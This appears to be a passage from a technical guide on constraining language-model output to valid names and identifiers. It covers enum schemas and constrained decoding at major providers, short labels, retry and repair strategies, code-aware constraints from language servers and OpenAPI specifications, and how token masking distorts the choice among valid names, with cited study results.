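      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["get_user", "get_user_by_email", "get_order", "list_orders"]
    }
  },
  "required": ["function_name"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The provider turns the schema into a mask and applies it while the model generates its output. A model that would otherwise have produced `get_user_by_id` has to return one of the four listed names.

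All the large providers offer this. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guarantees that responses follow the schema and contain no invalid enum values. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* gives a similar guarantee, with some exceptions, and attributes it to constrained decoding. Google Cloud's *Structured output* also guarantees that responses follow the schema. Developers who run open models themselves can use vLLM, a popular open-source server for language models. Its *Structured Outputs* describes a `choice` setting that returns exactly one of the listed strings.

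In function calling, the model writes the name and arguments of a function for the application to run, and either can be invalid. Setting `strict: true` guarantees that both are valid, according to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, calls follow the schema reliably in strict mode but only on a "best effort" basis without it. Of OpenAI's two main APIs, Chat Completions is non-strict by default, while Responses converts the schema to strict mode if it can and otherwise falls back to best effort. The only sign of the fallback is `strict: false` in the response, so it is safer to request strict mode explicitly, which makes the API reject an incompatible schema.

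Google promises in *Function calling* that calls follow the schema in two modes, `ANY` and `VALIDATED`, but makes no such promise for the default mode, `AUTO`. `ANY` forces the model to call a function in every response, even when none is suitable. `VALIDATED`, which Google still labels a preview, also lets the model answer in ordinary language.

### Limits on long or changing lists

OpenAI allows 1,000 enum values per schema. If a single field has more than 250 values, their combined length can't exceed 15,000 characters. That is enough for 416 UUIDs of 36 characters each, or 882 names as long as `get_user_by_email`.

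Anthropic and Google don't state a maximum number of enum values, but both reject schemas that are too complex. Anthropic stops compiling a schema after 180 seconds, and limits each request to 20 strict tools, 24 optional parameters and 16 parameters that accept more than one type. Google Cloud says long enums can cause errors and recommends shortening the names or removing some.

Constrained decoding can handle far longer lists, as *PackMonitor* did with 700,000 package names. dottxt's *Your enum has 10,000 values. The model needs 6* cites SNOMED CT, a medical vocabulary with more than 350,000 concepts, and notes that one patient's notes involve only a few of them. dottxt sells a system that accepts a separate list of allowed values with each request. An application can do much the same with any provider by building the schema from a shortlist.

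Changing the list can cause delays. Anthropic compiles each new schema on first use and keeps the result for 24 hours after the last use. On Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers models from several companies, the first compilation can take up to a few minutes, according to AWS's *Get validated JSON results from models*. OpenAI's documentation is inconsistent about whether the delay applies to every new schema or only to fine-tuned models. A code-search assistant that puts a new list of functions in the schema for every question might therefore be delayed every time.

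Anthropic caches compiled schemas separately from messages and with weaker protection for health data, so it tells developers not to put patients' health information in enum values. A hospital application would need another way to restrict the model to a list of patient records.

### When the schema guarantee lapses

A model may refuse a request for safety reasons, and the refusal doesn't have to follow the schema. OpenAI puts refusals in a separate field. Anthropic marks them with a special stop reason but still returns a success status code, so an application that checks only for errors could mistake a refusal for an answer.

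The response can also reach its token limit before the JSON is complete, even if the enum value is short, because other fields may be long. An OpenAI employee explained on Simon Willison's Weblog in 2024 that a model can go wrong and keep generating technically valid output until it reaches the limit, and the developer pays for all of it. An enum field can't cause such a loop, because every listed name has a fixed length, but a free-text field beside it can.

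Anthropic doesn't guarantee that the model's output will match the capitalisation in the list. In its example, the list contains "Conversation topic 3" and the model returns "Conversation Topic 3", with no error or warning. The change usually affects a word that follows a space, so it is more likely in product names than in function names. Anthropic recommends ignoring case when comparing values and avoiding lists in which two values differ only in case.

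Some settings weaken the restriction without causing an error. Google Cloud ignores schema fields that it doesn't support. OpenAI turns strict mode off when a fine-tuned model calls several functions at once. vLLM may disable the restriction for Qwen3 Coder models in reasoning mode unless the developer sets an extra option. An application should therefore look up the returned value in its own list even when it uses an enum field. Google's *Structured outputs* advises developers to always validate values.

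### Short labels

An application can also number the items and ask the model for a number. For the small repository, the prompt would contain this list:

1. `get_user`
2. `get_user_by_email`
3. `get_order`
4. `list_orders`

If the model outputs `1`, the application looks up the number in its own table and gets `get_user`. The model never writes the function name, so it can't misspell it.

Short labels help most with long random IDs. *The Account Number Your LLM Could Not Actually Copy* (tianpan.co, 2026) cites a benchmark in which a UUID took 24 tokens and an English word about 1.25. With raw UUIDs, the model made about 48 errors per run when processing 200 items that referred to 100 different IDs. BoundaryML describes a similar benchmark that compares UUIDs with integers, and notes that a program could do this grouping task without a model. The task is useful for testing because it is easy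 to check, but its error rate may not carry over to an application that needs one ID per answer. Guo and colleagues found that the strongest models copy single random strings almost perfectly.

As with unlisted names, small error rates add up when a response contains many IDs. A model that copies each ID correctly 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, gets all of them right in 90% of responses with 100 IDs and 37% of responses with 1,000. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026), a study of copying random decimals into code, found that accuracy fell faster than this calculation predicts, because the accuracy per number also declined as the list grew.

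An application that uses short labels needs a reliable table to translate them back into the real identifiers. In *LLMs as Unreliable Narrators*, software developer Nikhil Verma recommends labels such as `ITEM-1` for long conversations and keeps each item's label the same throughout. If the application renumbered its items after each search, the model could use an old `2` for an item that is now `5`, and the application would open the wrong record.

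His sample code for enum fields shows what can go wrong without such a table. It lists two items titled "Report" as "Report" and "Report (2)", but searches for the model's choice among the original titles. If the model correctly chooses "Report (2)", the code rejects the answer because no item has that title.

### Position and label bias

A model may favour an item because of its place in the list (position bias) or its label (label bias). In *PageRecall* (2026), a system answering 50 multiple-choice questions chose D 22 times, C 12 times, and A and B 8 times each, although the right answers were probably spread about evenly. D was also the last option, so these counts can't distinguish the two biases. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some models avoided D instead, but it can't distinguish the two biases either.

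*Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) separated the effect of an item's position from the effect of its number by reversing the numbering. With longer lists, the models increasingly chose items near the beginning, although the right answers were spread evenly. They still did so when the numbers ran backwards, so position was the main cause. Better labels won't remove this bias, and it probably affects lists of plain names too.

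A developer can test for position bias by moving the right answer through every position, as *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) does. For the small repository, this means asking the question about a numeric ID four times, with `get_user` in a different position each time. If the model is right only when `get_user` comes first, the order of the list is affecting its choice.

To reduce the bias, the system in *PageRecall* asks each question three times with the options in different orders and uses the majority answer. This triples the number of calls, and the evidence that it helps is weak. Accuracy on a development set rose from 85.4% to 90.2%, but only two answers changed. Asking for the name as well as the number may also help. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that reordering the options has much less effect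 when the application uses the model's full answer text.

### Labels outside the range

With short labels alone, the model can still answer `5` when the list has four items. The application must reject such an answer, because replacing `5` with the nearest valid number would select `list_orders` arbitrarily.

Code can make this mistake without any explicit replacement. The labels start at 1 but Python list positions start at 0, so a program might subtract 1 from the model's answer to find the item. If the model answers `0`, the program looks up position −1, which Python interprets as the last item, and returns `list_orders` without an error. Looking up the label in a table that contains only `1` to `4` avoids this, as does using an enum field with those four values.

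Models can also change the form of a label. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026) tested tools that replace personal details with placeholders and restore them after the model has answered. A model had rewritten 43 placeholders with square brackets in one answer and 29 in another. The evaluation program had not counted them, and including them lowered two scores from 99.8% and 100% to 96.8%. The program that reads the answer determines whether such a change loses information. That program could safely accept `item 1` for `ITEM-1`, since only one label fits, but it should reject `ITEM-1 or 2`.

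Short labels make some errors harder to detect. A random mistake in a UUID almost always produces an ID that matches no record, so a lookup catches it, but a mistake in a label from 1 to 4 usually produces another valid label. If the application asks for both the label and the name, it can reject answers where the two don't match, such as `2` with `get_user` when `2` is the label for a different name.

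### Lookup and retry

An application can let the model write freely, look up each name, and reject any that isn't on the list. If the model returns `get_user_by_id` and the code-search assistant finds no such function, it asks the model again. The developer sees only names that are on the list. This check works with any model and gives the same guarantee as masking, although the two methods may select different listed names.

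Retries cost time and money. If each attempt fails with probability p, independently of the others, the expected number of attempts is

(1 − p) + 2p(1 − p) + 3p²(1 − p) + … = 1/(1 − p)

The application also needs a limit on retries, after which it reports that it has no answer. The probability that all k allowed attempts fail to produce a listed name is pᵏ.

| Failure rate per attempt | Expected attempts without a limit | Chance that three attempts all fail |
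|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 0.01% |
| 20% | 1.25 | 0.8% |
| 50% | 2 | 12.5% |
| 68.4% | 3.16 | 32% |
| 90% | 10 | 72.9% |

The 68.4% is the probability of `get_user_by_id` in the earlier masking example. Listing the names in the prompt lowers the failure rate, so far fewer retries are needed. Retrying whole responses can take many attempts if each contains many names. In the Online-CADCOM study, 91.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses contained an unlisted name even with all three measures in place, so an application that rejected them would need about 12 attempts on average. Asking again only for the invalid names would require generating less text.

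A lookup in a public registry confirms only that a package exists. Hillah and colleagues therefore also check for warning signs such as a recent registration date or a missing author. In a test with 100 requests for niche or invented libraries, these checks flagged two packages that a plain lookup accepted, though the researchers don't claim that either is malicious.

### Why retries often repeat the error

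The formula assumes that every request has the same failure rate and that each retry is independent of earlier attempts. Suppose instead that a model always fails on 10% of requests and never on the rest. The formula predicts that 0.1% of requests will still fail after three attempts, but all of the original 10% will.

Real models fall between these extremes. Spracklen and colleagues found that a model often invents the same package name every time someone repeats the request. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) found a similar pattern for questions about terms with special local meanings. Of 229 wrong answers, 154 came from questions on which the model gave ten identical answers when sampled again.

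*Names Can Hurt* measured how well retries work for package names. A small Llama model failed the check on 114 of 300 requests (38%). If failures were independent, one retry should have fixed about 71 of these (62%), but it fixed only 28. The system then sent 85 of the remaining requests to a larger Llama model, which fixed 14.

Some of these repeated failures were probably mistakes by the checker. Of its 179 flags, 54 were for `pil`, `faiss` and four other names that match the import names of well-known libraries. The researchers treat these names as dubious lookalikes, but if the names came from import statements, the code was correct. A model would naturally write the same import again. The study therefore probably overstates how often models repeat invented names.

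A retry is more likely to succeed if the prompt changes. The application can tell the model that `get_user_by_id` doesn't exist and show it the valid names again, as Nikhil Verma's code does after a failed lookup. Switching to a model from another company may also help, though Churilov found that models from different companies can invent the same names.

### Replacing with the nearest valid name

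To avoid retries, an application can replace an unlisted name with the listed name whose spelling is closest. This can select the wrong function, as in the earlier `get_user_by_id` example, and it can do so even when only one character differs. Suppose a developer wants all of a customer's orders and the model outputs `get_orders`. The closest listed name is `get_order`, one edit away, but that function loads only one order. The right function, `list_orders`, is three edits away.

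With random IDs the replacement is even less reliable, because similar spelling doesn't indicate similar content. If a model writes account number 48213 and only 48218 exists, the application could open a stranger's account. Hillah and colleagues use similarity more cautiously, only to classify errors. If a registered package is one edit away from an invented name, their checker labels the error a probable misspelling.

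Replacement is safer when the application ignores only differences that have no meaning in its list. For example, it could ignore capitalization and underscores, so that `getUser` matches only `get_user`. `get_orders` would still match nothing, so the application would reject it. If two listed names differ only in these details, the application should reject an answer that matches both instead of choosing between them.

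### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Guarantee | Main cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enum field | a listed name, except after refusals, truncation and the other lapses above | possible delay for each new list, and limits on its length | a provider or server that enforces schemas |
| Short labels | a listed item, if the application rejects unknown labels | a translation table, and errors that are harder to detect | any model |
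| Lookup with rejection | a listed name or no answer | retries, which may repeat the error | any model |
| Lookup with nearest-name replacement | a listed name | more names that are valid but wrong | any model |

These methods can be combined. An application could use an enum field with the values `1` to `100`, list the name currently assigned to each number in the prompt, and convert the model's answer back to a name afterwards. The schema would stay the same when the names changed, so the provider wouldn't have to compile it again, and a hospital's record numbers would stay out of the cached schema. If only 40 items were in use, the model could still answer `73`, and the application would have to reject it.

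## Functions, variables and parameters whose valid set depends on context

An enum field uses one list of names, which stays the same while the model writes its answer. When a model writes code, the valid names change from line to line. Suppose it adds this function to the small repository:

```
def contact_address(customer_id):
    account = get_user(customer_id)
    return account.email
```

Suppose also that `get_user` has one parameter, `user_id`, and returns an account with the attributes `id`, `name` and `email`. Each position in the code then has its own valid set.

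| Position | Valid names |
|---|---|
| before the `=` in line 2 | any well-formed name, because the line creates a variable |
| the value inside `get_user(...)` | `customer_id` and names defined outside the function, but not yet `account` |
| the parameter name, as in `get_user(user_id=...)` | `user_id` only |
| after `account.` | `id`, `name`, `email` |
| inside the next function | neither `customer_id` nor `account`, unless that function defines them |

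A single list of every name in the repository would accept `account.customer_id`, even though accounts have no such attribute. It would also wrongly reject `account` in line 2, where the model is creating a new name.

### Why a grammar is not enough

Many constrained decoding programs enforce a formal grammar, which describes how the symbols of a language fit together. Python's grammar allows a variable name to be almost any sequence of letters, digits and underscores that doesn't start with a digit. `get_user(client_number)` is grammatical even if nothing defines `client_number`, and so is `get_user(colour="red")` even if `get_user` has no `colour` parameter. *Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Deterministic AST Analysis* (Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `pd.read_exel`, a misspelled function name from the pandas data library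 that any Python grammar accepts.

The grammars usually used to restrict output are context-free, so each rule applies in the same way wherever it occurs. To check a variable, a program has to compare it with the definitions earlier in the file, and a context-free rule can't refer to them. Nagy, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *ChopChop* that such grammars also can't express type safety, which means that every operation receives a kind of value it accepts. A program could write the current names into the grammar, but it would have to revise the grammar whenever a function ended or a line defined a variable.

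A grammar targets syntax errors, which cause a minority of compilation failures. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) cites earlier work by Mündler and colleagues, who observed that most of these failures come from type errors.

### Where the valid names come from

Compilers track which names exist at each point in a program, and a language server makes this information available while someone is still writing the code. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes it as essentially the front end of a compiler that keeps running and answers requests from the editor. The menu of attributes that appears when a programmer types `account.` usually comes from a language server. *Large Language Models and Language Server Protocol* (2026) counts 302 servers and 65 clients, such as editors, that use the standard protocol. It proposes using the servers to determine which identifiers a model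 may write at a given place.

The list of valid names can also be used to block invalid ones during generation. In 2023, Agrawal and colleagues introduced monitor-guided decoding. According to *PackMonitor*, this method analyses a repository and blocks continuations such as unavailable functions. The analysis can account for the installed version of each library, which matters because some names are valid only in some versions. *AdapTrack* (2025) gives PyTorch's `matrix_rank` as an example.

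Checking whether unfinished code can still become valid is harder than checking a finished program. Nagy and colleagues give the example of `1 + myString`, which most type checkers would reject because it adds a number to text. But the model might go on to write `1 + myString.length`, which adds two numbers, so the mask must allow the unfinished version. Their system, ChopChop, represents all the programs that could begin with the text so far, removes those that break the rules, and allows the token if any remain. No algorithm can do this check for every possible rule, so ChopChop sometimes approximates. Its type checker covers only part of TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript.

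Ordinary compilers need complete programs, so developers of constrained decoding systems often have to reimplement the language's rules for incomplete ones. *Generative Compilation* (2026) notes that Rust's compiler-related code has more than 600,000 lines. Existing systems therefore enforce only the syntax or a limited part of the type rules.

### Functions, arguments and valid pairs

Calls to a fixed set of functions are simpler, because a developer can write down the valid sets in advance. Wang, Jean and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Constraint Violations of In-Context Learning*, define three:

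- V_f, the valid functions
- V_a, the valid arguments of any function
- V_fa, the valid pairs of a function and one of its arguments

A call satisfies the constraint C_f if all its functions are in V_f, C_a if all its arguments are in V_a, and C_fa if all its pairs are in V_fa. In the small repository, V_f contains the four function names. If V_a contains `user_id`, `email` and `order_id`, there are 12 possible pairs, but perhaps only four are valid, such as `get_user` with `user_id`. The call `get_user(email="a@example.com")` satisfies C_f and C_a but violates C_fa, so separate lists of functions and arguments would not catch the error. Once the model has written a function name, the program enforces C_fa by allowing only the arguments paired with that function.

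Wang and colleagues tested GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, on 1,600 requests to a voice assistant. Before each request, the model saw ten example requests with their correct calls. Asked to "show my alarms for tomorrow", it wrote `SHOW_ALARMS` with the argument `DATE_TIME`. The function's real name is `GET_ALARM`, so the call violates C_f, which requires a valid function name, and C_fa, which requires the argument to belong to that function. The call satisfies C_a, which only requires a valid argument name, because other functions accept `DATE_TIME`.

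| | Violates C_f | Violates C_a | Violates C_fa | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 9.8% | 3.0% | 12.1% | 22.9% |
| Constrained decoding | 0% | 0% | 0% | 24.2% |
| Similar examples in the prompt | 3.5% | 1.0% | 6.2% | 37.7% |
| Similar examples and constrained decoding | 0% | 0% | 0% | 37.7% |

At least 12.1% of the unrestricted calls broke a rule, but using the mask to remove all these violations made only 1.3% more of the calls exactly right. The mask evidently turned most of the invalid calls into valid but wrong ones. Choosing examples that resembled the request helped far more, and adding the mask to those examples didn't raise the number of right answers.

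Showing the model every name didn't prevent invention either. When Wang and colleagues chose examples that together covered every function and argument, the rate of C_f violations rose to 14.8%. GPT-NeoX is a weak model by current standards, so the rates are out of date, but the definitions apply to any model that calls functions.

### Turning a web API specification into constraints

A web API lets one program use another company's service over the internet. Each operation is an endpoint, which consists of a URL and an HTTP method such as GET (to read data) or POST (usually to send it). Most modern APIs have a specification in a standard format called OpenAPI, which lists every endpoint with its parameters and their data types. Constrained decoding can use this specification as its source of valid names.

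Maninger and colleagues wrote a program that converts an OpenAPI specification into regular expressions, which are patterns that describe permitted strings. The patterns narrow the choice in stages. For example, Instagram's specification contains an endpoint for recently tagged media:

1. After the model writes `axios.get(`, the program allows only URLs that accept GET. (Axios is a popular JavaScript library for web requests.)
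2. After the URL for recently tagged media, it allows only that endpoint's parameters, such as `count` and `min_tag_id`.
3. After `count`, it allows a number or a variable, but not a piece of text.

The patterns also prevent the model from setting a parameter twice or ending the call before supplying every required parameter. Unlike a list of names, these rules can correct calls in which every name is valid.

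The main test had 395 tasks, one for each endpoint of four APIs: Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack. Each task described in ordinary language what the call should do. The researchers ran the generated code without contacting the real service, and counted a call as correct only if its URL, method and arguments all matched the expected request. The model wrote the whole call in one version of the test, and only the arguments for a supplied endpoint in the other.

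They tested 24 open models, with these average results:

| | No help | Retrieved documentation | Constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whole call** | | | |
| Correct | 13% | 22% | 28% |
| Average relative change in correctness | – | +113% | +209% |
| Invented endpoints | 31% | 82% fewer | 0% |
| **Endpoint supplied** | | | |
| Correct | 26% | about 26% | 57% |
| Average relative change in correctness | – | −3% | +143% |
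| Calls with invented parameters | 39% | 60% fewer | 0% |

The relative changes are averages of each model's own relative change, and weak models improved most in relative terms. The averages are therefore larger than the absolute figures suggest, since 28% is only about 115% more than 13%. StarCoder 1B rose from 3% to 19%, more than a sixfold increase, while Code Llama 70B rose from 30% to 50%. The averages also cover slightly different models, because several wrote no working code without the constraints and one couldn't use them.

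With constrained decoding, an average of 28 in every 100 calls were entirely correct, and about 20 didn't run. Roughly half were valid but wrong. About 40 used a real endpoint that was wrong for the task, and about 12 used the right endpoint with the wrong arguments.

The restriction helped much more with parameters than with endpoints. Among the sixteen models that produced working code both with and without it, the average share of calls with the right endpoint rose from 38% to 45%, although about 30% of the unrestricted calls had used invented endpoints. The models must have mostly replaced the blocked endpoints with real but wrong ones, or produced code that didn't run. The share of completely correct calls rose from 12% to 32%. Once a model has chosen the right endpoint, only a few parameters are possible and the program enforces the required ones, so blocking an error often leaves the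 right answer.

This also helps explain why Maninger and colleagues found large gains while Wang and colleagues found almost none. The voice-assistant test allowed any valid argument but, as described, did not require a call to be complete. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so the difference in gains may have other causes.

Combining constrained decoding with retrieved documentation raised correctness by 332% when the model wrote the whole call. When the endpoint was supplied, the combination raised correctness by 111%, less than constrained decoding alone did, because the documentation again led models to add unnecessary parameters.

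### Limits of the web API results

The researchers also tested 28 tasks from real programs on GitHub, covering 11 APIs. Without constrained decoding, the models got 47% of complete calls right, probably because these tasks use popular endpoints common in their training data. They still invented 29% of the endpoints. Constrained decoding again removed every invented endpoint and raised correctness by 69%, but 6 of 23 models got worse. With so few tasks, one answer changes a model's score by almost four percentage points.

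All the open models date from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4o is closed, so the researchers couldn't restrict its output. Without help, it got 58% of the 395 calls entirely right and invented 15% of the endpoints. Newer models would probably gain less from the restriction.

The restriction also lowered the share of whole calls that ran from 92% to 81%, excluding models that had never produced working code. The prototype slowed generation from about 30 tokens per second to between 7 and 10, although Maninger and colleagues expect an optimised version to have almost no overhead.

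An OpenAPI specification doesn't contain everything needed for a valid call. Google Calendar's specification mentions a maximum of 250 for `maxResults` only in a written description, so the program doesn't enforce it. The model can also pass a variable instead of a fixed value. The patterns check that the variable's name is well formed, but they have no list of the program's variables and can't check the chosen variable's value or type. A call can therefore contain an invented variable even when its endpoint and parameters are all valid.

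### Why Python libraries are harder

Python libraries rarely come with a specification as complete as an OpenAPI specification. Miranda-Pena and colleagues tried to build one from docstrings, the descriptions that programmers attach to functions. They converted the functions and parameters into a grammar, which they used to check finished code and to restrict the output of three small models as it was generated. The restriction had mixed results on three sets of programming questions. The table gives the share of responses that failed with an error typical of invented library features, before and after the restriction.

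| Model | DS-1000 | Odex | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.4% → 12.6% | 5.4% → 4.8% | 22.2% → 18.1% |
| Granite 3B | 10.4% → 6.7% | 8.9% → 8.2% | 18.4% → 21.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.7% → 6.6% | 6.0% → 4.4% | 7.6% → 8.2% |

The rate fell in six of the nine cases and rose in three. The share of correct programs fell in six cases, including all three for Qwen3 8B. The guarantee of constrained decoding doesn't apply to this grammar, because the list is incomplete and the program doesn't recognise every place where a library name occurs.

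Some of the gaps come from the way Python programs import names. The grammar recognises a library call by the library's name or usual abbreviation, such as `np` for NumPy. If the code imports `CountVectorizer` directly and then writes `CountVectorizer(punctuation_pattern=...)`, the call contains neither, so the grammar doesn't detect the invented parameter. The grammar also rejects some valid code, because docstrings don't list everything in a library. For example, it marks `tf.int32`, a real TensorFlow data type, as an error.

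Other gaps occur because the type of a Python value may be unknown until the program runs. In pandas, for example, an operation can return a Series for one column and a DataFrame for two. These have different methods, so the valid names after `result.` depend on the data.

Miranda-Pena and colleagues also tested Mypy and Pyright, two established tools that check types in Python code without running it. The highest detection rate for invented features was 85% across the three methods, six models and three sets of questions. But the researchers inspected 600 cases by hand and found that the tools often flagged a program containing an invention for some other reason. On the Odex sample, Mypy and Pyright together flagged 19% of the cases but correctly identified the invention in only 4%.

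The researchers used the same inspection to derive an upper bound for such tools of 77% on DS-1000, 70.5% on Odex and 48.5% on BigCodeBench. The highest measured detection rate exceeds this bound because it includes flags that were correct by luck. The bound also depends partly on the benchmark questions, not only on Python. More than a third of the sampled failures on Odex and BigCodeBench came from ambiguous questions, such as those that didn't say what type of data the function would receive, and no check of library names could fix these failures.

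### Names that the program is about to define

Even a complete list of library names omits the names that a program defines. In Python, a function can call another function that appears further down the file, as long as the second function is defined by the time the call runs. A model might therefore write a call to `send_invoice()` and define the function twenty lines later. When the model writes the call, there is no way to determine whether a definition will follow. Blocking such calls would prevent a common style of programming, but allowing them would also allow calls to functions that the model never defines.

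A language can avoid this problem by requiring definitions to come first. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (Li, Rahili and Zhao, 2025) presents such a language, sLua, a restricted version of the scripting language Lua. Every local variable needs a declared type, as in `local range: number = 5;`. After `local`, the model can choose a new name. After `number =`, the program allows only expressions that produce a number, including suitable variables and functions already in scope. When the statement ends, the program adds `range` to its record of names and types, and when a block of code ends, it removes the names declared in that block.

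The program keeps small grammars for different parts of the language and fills them with the current names from this record. Updating the grammars as the code grows overcomes the limits of a fixed grammar. Declared types make this fast, because the program can determine the expected kind of expression before the model starts writing it.

Li, Rahili and Zhao used sLua to create new abilities for characters in a video game, where no programmer would check the code before it ran. They prove that every completed script stops and runs without errors. To guarantee this, they had to leave out ordinary features such as recursive functions and data structures that can grow, limit loop repetitions, and design the game's 55 functions carefully. The guarantee therefore wouldn't carry over to a typical Python or JavaScript project.

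In 80 test runs with Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, the restricted method failed only when the model exceeded the 1,500-token limit, usually by repeating itself. Unrestricted models typically failed because they invented variables or used incorrect syntax. The restriction didn't guarantee better scripts. When both methods could retry after a failure, unrestricted Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 38 results in the highest quality band and restricted Qwen produced 33. Claude also scored the results, so the comparison may favour its own work. The restricted method generated 7.6 tokens per second, compared with 18.9 without the restriction.

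### Checking the code afterwards

A program that checks code after it is complete can use every definition, including `send_invoice` at the bottom of the file. Khati and colleagues built a repair tool that works this way. It loads each library that the code imports, gets a list of the library's public functions from Python, and compares the list with the calls in the code. The list comes from the installed library rather than its documentation, so it matches the version in use. If the code calls a function that doesn't exist, the tool replaces it with the one whose name has the closest spelling. It can also add missing imports and apply a few hand-written rules, such as replacing `read_excel` with `read_csv` when the file name ends in `.csv`.

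The tool was tested on 200 short Python programs, 161 with errors and 39 without. It detected 87.6% of the errors and raised no false alarms. Because only 39 of the programs were correct, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. The tool repaired 77% of the faulty programs. It repaired 98% of those with missing imports but only 70% of those with misspelled functions.

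These rates probably overstate how well the tool would work on ordinary model output. The researchers selected errors of the kinds the tool handles, and many were misspellings such as `read_exel`. Khati and colleagues give invented parameters as a leading example of the problem, but their tool's list contains functions but not their parameters, and invented parameters weren't among the three main kinds of error in the test.

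Some repairs replaced an invented function with a valid but wrong one. In one case, the tool changed `np.arrya` to `np.array`, which creates an array, but the task called for `np.mean`, which calculates an average.

An application can also return the error to the model and ask for a correction. Miranda-Pena and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3-mini faulty programs with reports from Mypy or Pyright, and more of the programs ran afterwards. They conclude that invented library features are hard to repair, but they measured the share of remaining errors that involve such features, which can stay the same even if the number of these errors falls. On DS-1000 the share fell for all six models, from 8–25% to 2–14%, but on Odex it rose for the three small models.

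Generative Compilation checks for errors while the model is still writing. It turns the unfinished code into a program that the ordinary compiler can process, then matches the compiler's messages to the original text. Developers don't have to rewrite the language's rules, and the model receives an explanation of the error. A mask removes the forbidden token without explanation and can't change the preceding code, even when the mistake began several lines earlier.

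## Whether the restriction changes which valid name is chosen

A mask acts on one token at a time and can't revise earlier tokens. Two results about how this affects the choice among valid names are both correct, though they seem to conflict, because they compare masking with different alternatives. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that masking never makes an allowed right answer less likely if the prompt and output format stay the same. *AdapTrack* gives an example in which masking raises the probability of an unsuitable function from 0.20% to 57.70%, making it the most likely answer.

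### Why the right name doesn't lose probability

Masking divides the probability of each allowed token by the total probability of all the tokens allowed at that step. If these totals are Z₁, Z₂ and so on along a listed name of T tokens, then

masked probability = original probability / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Each Z is a sum of probabilities, so it can't exceed 1, and dividing by it can't lower a name's probability. That probability rises if the mask blocks any token with nonzero probability along the way. Otherwise, every Z is 1 and the probability stays the same.

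In the small repository, Z is 1 at every step of `get_user`, so the name's probability stays at 0.18. For `get_user_by_email`, Z is 0.05 after `get_user_by`, and dividing by it raises the name's probability from 0.036 to 0.72.

The same holds when a program always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. If the program would have produced the right name without a mask, it still does with one, because the mask blocks none of the name's tokens and each is still the most probable at its step.

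The proof assumes that the mask allows the right answer, and that any reasoning before the answer is the same with and without the mask. It also covers only one way of splitting the answer into tokens, so it doesn't apply to a mask that blocks the others.

### How a wrong name can gain much more

The example in *AdapTrack* involves PyTorch, a machine-learning library whose developers moved the function for the rank of a matrix from `torch.matrix_rank` to `torch.linalg.matrix_rank`. The model has to complete a short piece of code that specifies PyTorch 2.0, defines a function called `matrix_rank`, and breaks off after `return torch.`

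| Continuation | Status in PyTorch 2.0 | Without the mask | With the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| `matrix_rank` | no longer exists | 57.44% | 0% |
| `linalg.matrix_rank` | valid and right | 19.21% | 20.12% |
| `matrix_power` | valid but wrong | 0.20% | 57.70% |

The model begins with `matrix` 60.46% of the time. The mask allows this because several valid functions, including `matrix_power`, start with it. After `matrix_`, the model gives `rank` a probability of 99.59%, but the mask blocks it, and most of that probability goes to `power`. The correct function begins with `linalg`, so it receives none of that probability.

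The theorem holds here, since the right function became slightly more likely. But `matrix_power` became nearly 300 times more likely, only because it starts the same way as the name the model would otherwise have written.

*AdapTrack* expresses the distortion as a change in the ratio between two valid names, A and B:

masked A / masked B = (original A / original B) × (product of B's Z values / product of A's Z values)

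Without the mask, `get_user` is five times as likely as `get_user_by_email`. The mask multiplies this ratio by the second factor, 0.05, so `get_user` becomes only a quarter as likely as `get_user_by_email`. If the two products were equal, the mask would not change the ratio.

*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) attributes the problem to a lack of lookahead. The program chooses each early token without accounting for how many of the possible continuations are forbidden. This can distort the result even when the model has no preference for a forbidden answer. Suppose a model writes five random binary digits, and the constraint allows `00000` and every string that begins with 1. There are 17 allowed strings, so each should have a probability of 1/17, as *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) explains. With masking, the first digit is 0 half the time, and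 `00000` is the only allowed string that begins with 0, so it gets a probability of 1/2.

### Masking compared with true conditioning

The alternative to masking in these examples is true conditioning, which removes the unlisted names and scales up the probabilities of all the listed ones by the same factor. In the small repository, the probabilities of the listed names total 0.316 before any restriction, so conditioning would raise `get_user` from 0.18 to 0.18 / 0.316 = 0.57.

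| Name | No restriction | Masking | True conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_user` (right) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| `get_order` | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| `get_user_by_email` | 0.036 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| `get_user_by_id` (invented) | 0.684 | 0 | 0 |

Nguyen and colleagues find that a model chooses the right name no less often with masking than with no restriction, but *AdapTrack* reports that it does so much less often with masking than with true conditioning.

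Masking also changes the kind of mistake. Without the mask, 68% of answers name a function that doesn't exist, which causes an obvious error, and 14% name a real but wrong function. With the mask, 82% name a real but wrong function. The answer is right equally often either way, but with the mask almost every mistake is hard to notice.

Masking does more harm when it blocks the correct name as well as invalid ones. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* describes a mask for TypeScript that rejects calls to functions defined later in the file. One model wrote `is`, the start of a call to `isPalindrome`, which it would normally have defined later. The mask blocked that name, so the model completed the call as `isNaN`, a built-in function that checks for something else. The program compiled but gave wrong results. On other attempts, the model repeated itself until it ran out of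 time or tokens.

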